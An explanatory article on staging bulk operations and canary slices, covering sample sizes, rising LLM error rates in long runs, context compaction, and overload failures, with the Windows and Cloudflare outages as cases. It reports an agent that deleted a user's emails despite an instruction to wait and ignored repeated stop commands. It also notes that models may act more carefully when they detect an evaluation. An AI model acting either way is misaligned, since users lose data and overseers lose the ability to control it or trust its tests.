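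Most of the following sections deal with cases where one of these assumptions fails. Examining a larger slice often doesn't help in these cases. If the check can't detect an error, examining 3,000 records is no better than examining 20. Similarly, *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, warns that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement.

### Sample sizes in audits and inspections

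Inspectors have long used such calculations. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military applied acceptance sampling to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so inspectors tested a random sample from each lot and accepted or rejected the lot based on the result.

The sample sizes in official tables look small for catching rare errors. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) sets a first sample of 34 for lots of 401 to 10,000 items, and only 52 for lots above 100,000. Inspectors accept the lot if they find no defects among the 34 and reject it if they find four or more. With one to three defects, they draw another 34 and accept the lot if the two samples together contain no more than three. Financial auditors use similar numbers. In an example from PCAOB's standard, finding no deviations in 60 items can support the conclusion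 that the true rate is no more than 5 percent, which matches the rule of three. HUD (2011), an audit guide from the US housing department, gives 48 items for a 5 percent limit and 23 for a 10 percent limit at 90 percent confidence, compared with 45 and 22 from the detection formula.

These samples are small because the people who use them tolerate high error rates. The defence table is designed to reject lots in which at least 10 percent of items are defective. A lot with 1 percent defective would pass on its first sample 71 percent of the time. The 5 percent error rate an auditor tolerates would mean 500 bad addresses in the billing job. That rate may be acceptable when checking whether clerks followed a procedure, but a company about to change the records itself will usually want a stricter limit.

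The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item whose misstatement alone could exceed the tolerable amount, and to sample only from the rest. This practice carries over well to the billing company, which can check each of its largest customers' records by hand and randomly sample only from the others.

### Sample sizes in software releases

Software companies more often compare two groups than look for a single bad item. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft releases new versions of Office through a series of user groups called rings. In each ring, some users get the new feature and a randomly chosen control group does not.

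| Ring | Users | Time in the ring | Smallest change Microsoft aims to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and staff volunteers) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | About 10% |
| Internal (other staff) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | About 10% |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | 1–3% |
| Production | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% |

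The team estimates how many users it needs with an approximate formula, n = 16σ² / (Δμ)², where μ is the average of a measurement such as the crash rate, σ is its standard deviation, and Δ is the relative change to detect. The 16 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. Because Δ is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users.

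In the logs of several hundred Office releases, 35 percent of releases produced a significant change in measures such as crashes and loading time in the first two, small rings, and 79 percent of those changes showed up within three days. About 30 percent of releases still produced such a change in the later, larger rings. Most of these later changes were smaller than 10 percent, too small to detect with the number of users in the early rings.

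This method works poorly for the billing job. Suppose 1 percent of invoices fail in an ordinary month, and the conversion raises that to 1.1 percent. By Microsoft's formula, the company would need about 160,000 converted customers and as many unconverted ones to detect the increase, but it has only 10,000 customers. The company will learn far more by comparing each converted address with its original, because this reveals errors without the need to separate them from ordinary failures.

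### The Windows 10 update of October 2018

In October 2018, Microsoft released a Windows 10 update that deleted some users' files. The error was rare enough to escape a small test, but it also escaped a large one for other reasons. Windows lets people move folders such as Documents to another location, and some users had done so without moving the files already there. The update deleted the old folders, which Microsoft's developers expected to be empty duplicates, along with any files still in them.

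Microsoft wrote in *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) that users had reported actual data loss in 0.01 percent of installations. It had offered the update only to people who manually checked for it, and it paused the release after two days. At that rate, a test needs about 30,000 installations for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected user. The true rate may have been higher, since not everyone who loses files reports it.

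Microsoft had enough testers to find the bug. Its preview programme, Windows Insider, has more than a million users, according to Xia and colleagues. If only a tenth of them had installed the update, about ten would have lost files at the reported rate. Some testers did lose files and told Microsoft months before the release, according to bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims* (2018). Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft* (2018) explains that the company attributed the reports to a different bug and so did not deal with them right away. Microsoft also skipped its usual last preview ring.

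The sample was therefore large enough to contain the error, but the people reading the results did not recognise it. Ten reports are easy to overlook among feedback from a million people. Microsoft responded by letting testers mark how severe a problem is, so that a few reports of lost files stand out from many minor complaints. A company that stages a bulk operation can similarly halt on a single report of lost data, however low the overall error rate is.

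### Forecasting errors that have not happened yet

A slice without errors normally shows only that the error rate is probably below some limit. When a language model handles each item separately, running the same items repeatedly can reveal more, because the model's answers can vary. For example, if it converts an awkward address correctly 97 times out of 100, a single attempt would probably miss the problem, but 100 attempts would probably expose it.

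In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this idea to forecast whether a model that behaves well in a small test will misbehave somewhere among a much larger number of requests. For each test request, they estimated the probability p of the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, even if it never occurred in the test. The largest p tends to rise as more requests are drawn, and they found that it does so in a regular way. If one plots −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of requests, the highest values fall roughly on a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

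When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72 percent were. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin for someone deciding whether to go ahead, but a slice that runs without errors gives no estimate of the worst case on its own.

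An agent could apply the method in a dry run, so that the repeated attempts change nothing. Converting 100 addresses 100 times each takes 10,000 attempts, as many as converting the company's whole manifest once, so the method makes sense mainly for much longer lists. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the riskiest. The method is useless for the comma script, which makes the same mistake on the same address every time.

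The experiments used Claude models from 2024, and the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test. Each line is fitted to only ten requests, so a different random sample can shift it noticeably. The researchers also took the test requests and the later ones from the same source and did not study cases where the two differ, so a forecast from 100 British addresses would not cover the German ones.

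## Why an agent's error rate can rise as the run gets longer

The detection formula assumes that the last item in a run is no more likely to go wrong than the first. The comma script meets this assumption, but a model that judges each address separately may not. Everything the model has read and written stays in its context, the text from which it produces its next answer. By the 400th record, the context contains 399 other addresses and the model's conversions of them. If the error rate rises as the context fills, 20 correct conversions at the start of the run are weak evidence that the 400th will be correct.

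### Long lists in a single request

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave sixteen models lists of 2 to 2,000 easy items. One task was to count the positive reviews in a list, and another was to count the odd numbers. The researchers used only items that every model had answered correctly on their own, so hard items can't explain the failures. The success rate fell slightly between about 20 and 100 items, dropped noticeably above 200, and was below 20 percent at 2,000.

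The number of items mattered more than the length of the text. When the researchers padded each item with irrelevant sentences, the text more than doubled in length but success barely changed. Across all runs, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the text. Among runs with the same number of items, length made almost no difference. A company that divides a job into batches should therefore limit the number of items in each batch as well as the amount of text.

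The scoring makes the collapse look worse than it is, because one wrong item usually spoils the final count. Even a constant error rate would look like a gentle decline followed by a collapse. At one error in 1,000 items, a model would get 90 percent of 100-item lists completely right, but only 37 percent of 1,000-item lists and 14 percent of 2,000-item lists.

Better evidence comes from a version of the test in which the models wrote down an answer for every item. Grok 4 Fast got at least one item wrong in only 22 percent of runs, but it averaged 117 wrong items in those runs. A constant error rate high enough to produce that many mistakes would have caused at least one error in nearly every run of 50 items or more. The errors must have been concentrated in certain runs, which contradicts the assumption that the error rate is constant and errors are independent. Other models made fewer mistakes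 per failed run, with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaging five or six.

In 171 of 4,620 runs, the model answered for the first items and left out the rest. Only 27 of those runs included a suggestion to split the list into batches. The harness should therefore count the results and compare the total with the number of items in the manifest.

### The accuracy cliff

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption of independent errors more directly in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repetitive tasks with a single right answer, such as moving every letter in a string one place along the alphabet or adding two long numbers. They usually set 100 problems at each length. The models had no tools, such as a calculator or a way to run code.

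If every step had the same independent chance of going wrong, the share of fully correct answers would fall exponentially with length. In the revised version of their paper, the researchers reject this pattern for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then fell much faster than an exponential curve. They describe the share of fully correct runs with the formula

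exp(−b × N × a^(N − 1))

where N is the number of steps, b is the error rate for a single step, and a is the factor by which the error rate grows with each additional step. If a is 1, the error rate is constant. The fitted values of a ranged from 1.003 to 1.10.

Suppose b is 0.0001 and a is 1.02. The table compares the formula with the forecast of a company that has tried only runs of 20 items and assumes that the error rate stays the same:

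| Items in one run | Forecast from runs of 20: fully correct | Formula: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 98.6% | 93% |
| 200 | 97% | 36% |
| 300 | 96% | under 0.01% |

With these values, the error rate per item is about 0.015 percent in a run of 20 items and 0.51 percent in a run of 200, about 35 times higher. The company would see no sign of this increase in the short runs.

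Hou and colleagues tried three other steep curves, which described the drop about as well as the formula. The four curves' estimates of the length at which half the runs fail were typically within 6 percent of each other. That length varied from 7 to 344 steps depending on the model and the task. These lengths can't be applied to the billing job, because each step was a single letter or digit and an address contains many. An agent with tools would also solve such puzzles by writing a short program, so the finding matters for work that no program can do, where the model has to judge each item itself.

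### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) identifies one reason accuracy declines. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

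The more errors the researchers planted in the conversation history, the worse the models did. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 if all their earlier answers were right, so the length of the conversation alone did little to reduce their accuracy. They still got worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers' explanation is that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another error when the text is full of them.

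Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may therefore be weak in current agents, most of which use reasoning models, but it is easy to guard against. If some of the first 20 conversions are wrong, the harness should open a new context that contains only the corrected instructions, because the bad conversions are still in view in the old conversation. In models without reasoning, Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier turns helped, while telling the model to check its own answers solved only part of the problem.

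Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the number of steps drives the decline, rather than context length. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. The runs either kept the full history, had it trimmed, or received all the instructions in one message. Success fell faster with a trimmed history, whereas trimming should have helped if long contexts were the problem. Accuracy per step also dropped within long runs, from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last.

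The study's design does not rule out other explanations. In most of the tasks, steps depended on earlier ones, as in tracking account balances. One wrong balance makes the later ones wrong even if the model handles every later step correctly, so the drop from 58 to 44 percent may partly be old errors carried forward. Trimming the history may also have removed facts that the model still needed. A constant error rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, so the study is weaker evidence for a rising rate than its title suggests. Its forecasts for longer tasks are also unreliable. An average reliability of 61 percent per step implies about 2 percent success after eight steps, but Mittal gives 42 percent.

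The models were also old or small, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. On a task that required tool calls, none of the nine succeeded in more than a third of its runs at 16 steps. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which take far more than 16 steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from between these two generations. In more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success still dropped sharply beyond a certain task length, and it did so at a much shorter length on website tasks than on database tasks.

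Newer models can clearly work for longer before their error rate rises sharply, but it is harder to say how much longer when the work consists of thousands of small, repetitive judgments. An agent writing software can run its program, see a test fail and fix the mistake, whereas an agent that puts a German postcode in the wrong field receives no such signal.

### The deleted inbox

A long run can also fail because the agent loses one of its instructions. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to tidy up email. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then pointed it at the real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts reproduced by Willison (2026).

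Yue's screenshot shows the agent running one command after another to trash every email older than a certain date that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from a phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. The agent continued, with a note to itself to "keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to shut the agent down.

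The agent later admitted that it had broken the instruction and promised to follow it in future, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Reports differ on how many emails were deleted. Windows Central reports hundreds, and Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

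Yue blamed context compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, the harness has a model summarise it, discards the original and lets the agent continue from the summary. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and by Yue's account the summary left out the instruction to wait. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" found in the agent's settings, but conceded that one might have remained.

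Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success with the "toy inbox". The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the agent had the instruction in view in every trial. A canary slice of 20 emails from the real inbox would also have been too small to trigger compaction, even with the right account and permissions.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue without permitting any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary had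 dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37 percent), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8 percent). Losing the instruction therefore made deletion much more likely, although most agents that lost it still deleted nothing.

That agent used a fairly weak model. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks lasting up to ten hours in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. For these two models, compacting earlier and more often hardly changed the quality of the work. But in a task that involved rebuilding a program under three rules, such as not using the internet, the first summary left out about one rule on average. About two of the three were gone by the tenth compaction, because each summary draws on the previous one and lost rules are never restored. The rules were lost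 even though the harness's instructions explicitly called for a summary that preserved the user's constraints.

Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading its own files, but a rule often exists only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Bulk operations depend on the second kind, such as "skip the accounts under audit". An agent that has forgotten which records to skip can still convert records as well as before, so checking the quality of the conversions may not reveal the error.

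### Small batches and fresh contexts

The simplest remedy is to replace one long context with many short ones. The harness gives the agent 20 records and the full instructions, saves the results, and opens a new context for the next 20. No context grows long enough to need compaction, and every batch starts under the same conditions as the canary slice. The slice is therefore a fair sample of the remaining records, which it isn't when the agent processes them at the end of a much longer conversation.

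Most of the benefit of smaller batches comes from keeping them well below the size at which errors rise sharply. With the example values in Hou and colleagues' formula, dividing the 10,000 billing records into batches of 200 would leave errors in about 32 of the 50 batches. Batches of 100 would leave errors in about 7 of 100, and batches of 20 in about 1.5 of 500. Giving the agent one record at a time would reduce the expected number of errors only to 1, and would mean sending the instructions 10,000 times instead of 500.

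Fresh contexts suit independent items, such as addresses, but they leave the agent with no record of how it handled odd cases. It may put "c/o Smith" in the street field in one batch and drop it in the next. The company can write such decisions into the instructions, but it must then test the new instructions on a new canary slice.

Steps that depend on earlier ones need more care. Suppose an agent removing duplicate customers has merged customer 12 into customer 7. Any later record that mentions customer 12 now belongs to customer 7, but an agent that starts with a fresh context has no record of this. It would be in the same position as the agents in Mittal's study that did worse with a trimmed history. The harness therefore has to save the list of merges after each batch and pass it to the next context. Someone should check the list at every stage, since a wrong entry will cause errors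 in later batches too.

Splitting up a connected task can help considerably if the pieces are rejoined correctly. Hou and colleagues tested this on a quantum mechanics task in which the model multiplies two long strings of symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed half the time at a length of about 80 when it worked in one go. Cutting the strings into two pieces raised that length to 136, and cutting them into three raised it to 155. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often got every piece right but joined them incorrectly. It joined two correct pieces properly 82 percent of the time and three pieces 76 percent of the time, so an ordinary program should do the joining where possible.

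### One script for everything

If someone can state the rule precisely, the agent can write a script once, and the harness can freeze it and run it on every item. The script's error rate doesn't rise with the length of the run, and the run no longer depends on the agent remembering its instructions. This works for dependent steps as well as independent ones. A program can reliably keep a running total over 10,000 entries, which the models in the study by Sinha and colleagues could not do.

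A canary slice easily exposes such a script's mistakes, as it did with the comma script. The billing company can have the script convert the ordinary addresses and set aside any line that doesn't match a known format. The agent then judges those few hundred lines in batches of 20, using a fresh context for each batch.

### Repeating the rules

Some long jobs can't be split into short contexts because each step depends on too much of what came before. In those jobs, the harness can repeat the important rules after every compaction. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating the instruction once after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. The researchers also had a small model read each of the user's messages and copy any standing rule to a separate list, which the harness added to every summary. Across three other kinds of task, the list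 preserved more than 90 percent of the rules, compared with 17 percent for ordinary summaries.

Repetition worked better in Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026). Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, broke it in 30 percent of runs after compaction, and never broke it once the harness had restored it. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses keep intact rather than summarize, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user message, as Yue's was.

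Repeating a rule does not always work, as the 13 remaining sessions in the inbox experiment show. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* also describes agents that overlooked a rule still in their context. One agent was told to leave sensitive system files alone and later deleted one of them. A reminder is an easy precaution for any long run, but if a deletion would be harmful, the harness should block it until someone approves (see the later section on enforcing the pause).

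### Checking late items and keeping the model fixed

If a batch has to be long, the check should include items from its end. For example, if an agent converts 500 records in one context, the check should cover the last 60 as well as the first 60. By the detection formula, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error if the error rate is 5 percent. Because the harness has shuffled the manifest, the late records should be no harder than the early ones, so a clear difference in error rate between the two groups suggests that the length of the run is the cause. The company can then shorten the batches before it continues.

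When steps depend on earlier ones, the final state is the best thing to check. If the last balance or the completed list of merges is right, most of the steps that led to it probably are too. If it is wrong, the company has to work backwards to find the first mistake, which is much easier if the harness saved the state after every batch.

All this evidence applies to one version of one model. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. When a smaller model wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark fell from 59 to 43 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. If the provider updates the model between the second stage and the third, the clean results from the first two stages come from a different agent. The company should request a specific dated version where the provider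 offers one, and keep the instructions and compaction settings fixed. If any of these has to change during the job, the next stage should be a new canary slice. This matters for both independent items and dependent steps, but much less for a frozen script, which no longer needs the model.

An agent may also behave differently in the canary slice because it recognises a trial. In 2026, system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, described models that showed signs of knowing when they were being evaluated. An agent that takes more care when it expects an inspection would make fewer errors in the slice than in the rest of the job. The system cards' findings come from laboratory tests, and it is unclear whether they apply to a slice of real customer records. A company can still avoid giving the agent obvious clues. The slice should consist of real records, and its instructions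 should match those of the later batches word for word, with no mention of a test or a stage number. The harness can track the stages without telling the agent which one it is in.

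## Failures that appear only at full volume

An agent that works in small batches with fresh contexts may convert every address correctly, but all of its batches still write to the same database. If too many writes arrive together, the database slows down or stops. A slice of 20 can't reveal this failure, however well it represents the manifest, because the failure doesn't belong to any record. The detection formula doesn't help either, because it is based on a fixed share of bad items, and here there are none. It also assumes that items don't affect one another, which is false here.

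### How correct changes add up to a failure

Items may compete for shared capacity. Many databases keep a second copy that answers read requests and applies each change slightly later than the original. If the original accepts 500 changes a second and the copy can apply only 400, the copy is a hundredth of a second behind after 20 changes, five seconds behind after 10,000, and more than eight minutes behind after a million. Programs that read from the copy then keep finding old addresses.

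Delays from locks can grow faster than the number of items. A write locks the data it is changing, and any other write to the same data has to wait. Twenty simultaneous writes form 190 pairs that could collide, while 10,000 form about 50 million.

Quotas are another kind of shared capacity. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of software that switches to a second AI provider when the first fails, gives the example of a backup provider that accepts 15 requests a minute and receives 100 at once. A trial with ten requests would have stayed within the quota. In a mass code change, the shared capacity may be the servers that test each repository (see the later section on code changes).

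Other limits apply to a running total. A bank may let 20 refunds through and freeze the account at the 300th, and a mail provider may accept the first 200 copies of a message and treat the next 5,000 as spam. The company can calculate some of these limits in advance. If each conversion costs two cents in model fees and the account has a spending limit of $100, the job will stop after 5,000 records. Fraud alarms and spam filters are harder to plan for, because their operators keep the thresholds secret so that criminals can't stay just below them.

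Unchanged items can also hide a fault by absorbing the failures it causes. Suppose an agent is patching 100 servers, and a patched server can't process one kind of request that makes up a fifth of the traffic. When a request fails, the system retries it once on another server. With ten servers patched, both tries land on patched servers about 0.9 percent of the time, so users see about 0.2 percent of all requests fail. Multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 2 percent for the full job, but the actual rate is 20 percent, because no unpatched servers remain to handle the retries. Counting failures on the first try avoids this mistake, since they rise from 2 percent of requests with ten servers patched to 20 percent with all 100.

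A change to a few records may affect all of them if a later system processes them together. Suppose an agent converts 20 of a billing company's 10,000 customer records in the first stage, and the company exports its whole customer list to one file every night. If the invoicing program rejects the entire file because of one unexpected field, the first stage causes invoicing to fail for every customer.

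### A service that is 60 percent busy

Response times give little warning that shared capacity is running out. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time, with handling times that also vary at random. Let s be the average handling time and u the share of time the server is busy. A new request finds on average u/(1 − u) requests ahead of it, each taking s, and then needs s itself. The average response time is therefore

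s × u/(1 − u) + s = s/(1 − u)

Suppose the customer database can handle ten requests a second, so s is 0.1 seconds, and ordinary traffic brings six. It is 60 percent busy and responds in 0.25 seconds on average. The agent's full job would add four requests a second for about 42 minutes, or 40 percentage points of load. The table shows what happens if the harness spreads part of the job over the same 42 minutes:

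| Share of the job | Added requests per second | Server busy | Average response time | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | 0.25 s | – |
| 1% | 0.04 | 60.4% | 0.253 s | 1% longer |
| 10% | 0.4 | 64% | 0.28 s | 11% longer |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 0.5 s | 2 times |
| 75% | 3 | 90% | 1 s | 4 times |
| 90% | 3.6 | 96% | 2.5 s | 10 times |
| 100% | 4 | 100% | Keeps rising | No limit |

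At 100 percent, the server has no spare time to catch up after a random cluster of arrivals, so the queue tends to grow for as long as the job runs. A company extrapolating from the 1 percent slice's response time would expect the full job to make responses 100 percent longer, or half a second.

Running the slice at full speed doesn't expose the problem either, because the slice ends before a long queue can form. Suppose the agent converts five records a second. The server then receives eleven requests a second and handles ten, so the queue grows by about one request a second. A slice of 20 records takes four seconds and adds about 0.4 seconds of waiting. The full job takes 2,000 seconds and leaves about 2,000 requests in the queue, which is more than three minutes of waiting.

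Real services usually have many servers, so their response times stay flat for longer as the load rises and then climb more steeply. A small slice therefore gives even less warning.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

In this model the queue drains once the job ends and the load drops back to 60 percent. Some real systems stay overloaded. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave such cases a common name and framework. A metastable failure develops in four steps:

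1. The system handles its normal load, but it lacks the capacity for the extra work that a failure would create.
2. A trigger, such as a bulk job, pushes the load above capacity, and requests begin to queue.
3. The wait grows longer than the callers' timeout, the time after which they give up. They send their requests again, while the server may still be working on the originals.
4. The trigger ends, but the repeated requests now keep the server full. New requests time out too and produce further repeats.

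*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server much like the one in the example. The server could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Callers gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server was still stuck when the simulation ended 30 minutes later. With five retries, five new requests a second can become 30, three times what the server can handle.

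The same server recovered when the researchers limited its queue to 35 requests instead of 150. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to work through, so callers have given up by the time their turn comes. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so any request that gets into it can still succeed.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) defines a system's safe load as its capacity divided by the largest factor by which a failure can multiply the work. If callers retry at most twice, each request can become three, and the safe load is a third of capacity. The database at 60 percent is above its safe load even if callers retry only once, though a small or short trigger may still pass without harm. Operators knowingly run systems above the safe load because staying below it would leave much of their capacity idle.

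Lost cache entries can sustain an overload, just as retries can. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90 percent of requests, and the database behind it can handle 300 requests a second. Suppose 2,000 requests arrive each second, so 200 reach the database. A bulk job then deletes the cached answer for every record it changes. If the job quickly changes 1 percent of the records, about 218 requests a second reach the database. If it changes 10 percent, 380 do, which exceeds the database's capacity. The database's answers then time out before they can refill the cache, so the overload continues.

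Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though some reports had too little detail to classify the failure as more than a plausible case. They added one from inside Twitter. The failures came from 11 organisations and included at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. About 45 percent were triggered by engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change, and about 35 percent involved a surge in load. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted just over three days. In more than half of the cases, engineers had to turn work away before the system recovered.

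Companies mostly write public reports about severe outages, so these figures don't show how often a bulk job will cause one. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls metastable failures rare, though common among widely reported cloud outages.

### How an agent's retries supply the feedback

Several layers of an agent's software may each retry the same step. OpenAI's Python library, for instance, retries a timed-out model call twice by default. If the agent's customer database library does the same, and the agent calls the tool up to three times when it fails, a single record can produce nine requests. With half the job running, the agent normally sends two requests a second and ordinary users send six, which is within the database's limit of ten. If the agent's requests start to time out, its share can rise to 18 a second. An agent that notices it has fallen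 behind might also start more workers, adding to the load.

The overloaded service may be the language model itself, since a job that gives each record to a separate worker agent sends the model thousands of calls. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested this with a small open model on a single graphics processor. Calls arrived at 60 percent of capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Callers gave up after waiting two minutes. Without retries, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. When callers retried up to three times, none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge received a response.

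Across three models, cancelling the work on a call once its caller had given up raised the delivery rate for later calls to only 13 to 38 percent, and service never fully recovered. Each cancelled call went to the back of the queue and typically reached the model less than half a second before its next deadline. In the one model that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, 79 to 85 percent of the work on reading prompts went to calls that were later abandoned.

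Two other remedies restored service. One attached each retry to the work already under way for the same call, which delivered every call, though some arrived late. It did not restore service when the system cancelled abandoned calls at once, because it needs the earlier work to be still running. The other limited retries to 10 percent of first attempts, but many calls from the surge never got an answer. A bulk operation can tolerate that better than a website can, because the harness can return to the unfinished items on the manifest when the service has recovered. The experiments used artificial traffic, so the percentages may not carry over to other services.

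The timing of retries matters too. In the example from *ContinuityBench*, the refused programs all wait exactly two seconds before trying again, so they make up to 3,000 attempts a minute against a quota of 15. Adding a random delay spreads the attempts out and gives the quota time to reset. A cap on the agent's request rate prevents much of this problem if it counts retries as well as first attempts.

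### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

A gradual change to a database at Cloudflare took down much of the company's network. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were changing permissions on a cluster, a group of machines that together run one database. Every five minutes, a program queried this cluster to build a file of "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to predict whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The query retrieved the columns of a table without specifying the database. On machines with the new permissions, the results also included columns from a second, underlying database, so the file contained many duplicates.

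The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare sent every new version of the file to its whole network at once. The staging had limited how many database machines had the new permissions, but a single one of those machines could produce a file for every Cloudflare server.

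The unchanged machines made the fault harder to identify. When the query ran on one of them, it produced a good file and the network recovered until the next bad file. Engineers suspected an attack. Once every machine in the cluster had the new permissions, the failure became constant. The first errors appeared at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers put back an older file. A backlog of login attempts and retries then overloaded the customer dashboard until added capacity restored it at about 15:30.

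Cloudflare would have found the duplicates if it had checked the new file's length after changing the first database machine. Distributing the file in stages would also have contained the damage, whatever had gone wrong upstream. The billing company can do both with its nightly export by comparing each new file with the previous one and sending the new file to one receiving program before the others.

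Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (December 2025) describes how the company would stage its configuration changes. Each team would define the stages of its rollout and the signs of success or failure, and a failed stage would roll back automatically. Cloudflare conceded that it rarely needs to change its whole network within seconds. It set a deadline of the end of March 2026 to cover all production systems.

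A change made as part of the plan caused another outage before the deadline. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task requested the blocks awaiting deletion but left the filter's value empty, so the server returned all 4,306 blocks. Because the task went through them gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Cloudflare was still building the system that would have released such changes in stages. It also promised a circuit breaker, a program that halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much.

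By May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work. A new internal tool, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if the network's health declines. Servers that can't read a new file now keep using the old one where possible. According to the company, the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. Cloudflare says internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some evidently still do.

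### Finding the limit before the full run

The easiest precaution is to measure how much capacity one item uses and multiply. If a conversion takes 0.1 seconds of server time and the agent plans four a second, the job will keep the server busy for an extra 40 percent of the time. Added to the usual 60 percent, that uses all the server's capacity, and the company can work this out from the first 20 records. It has to measure the conversions themselves rather than the server's total load, because a 1 percent slice raises that load by only 0.4 points, which ordinary fluctuations would hide. Multiplication underestimates collisions between locks. It also covers only the resources that someone thought to measure, and few people would have thought to count the features in a bot filter before changing database permissions.

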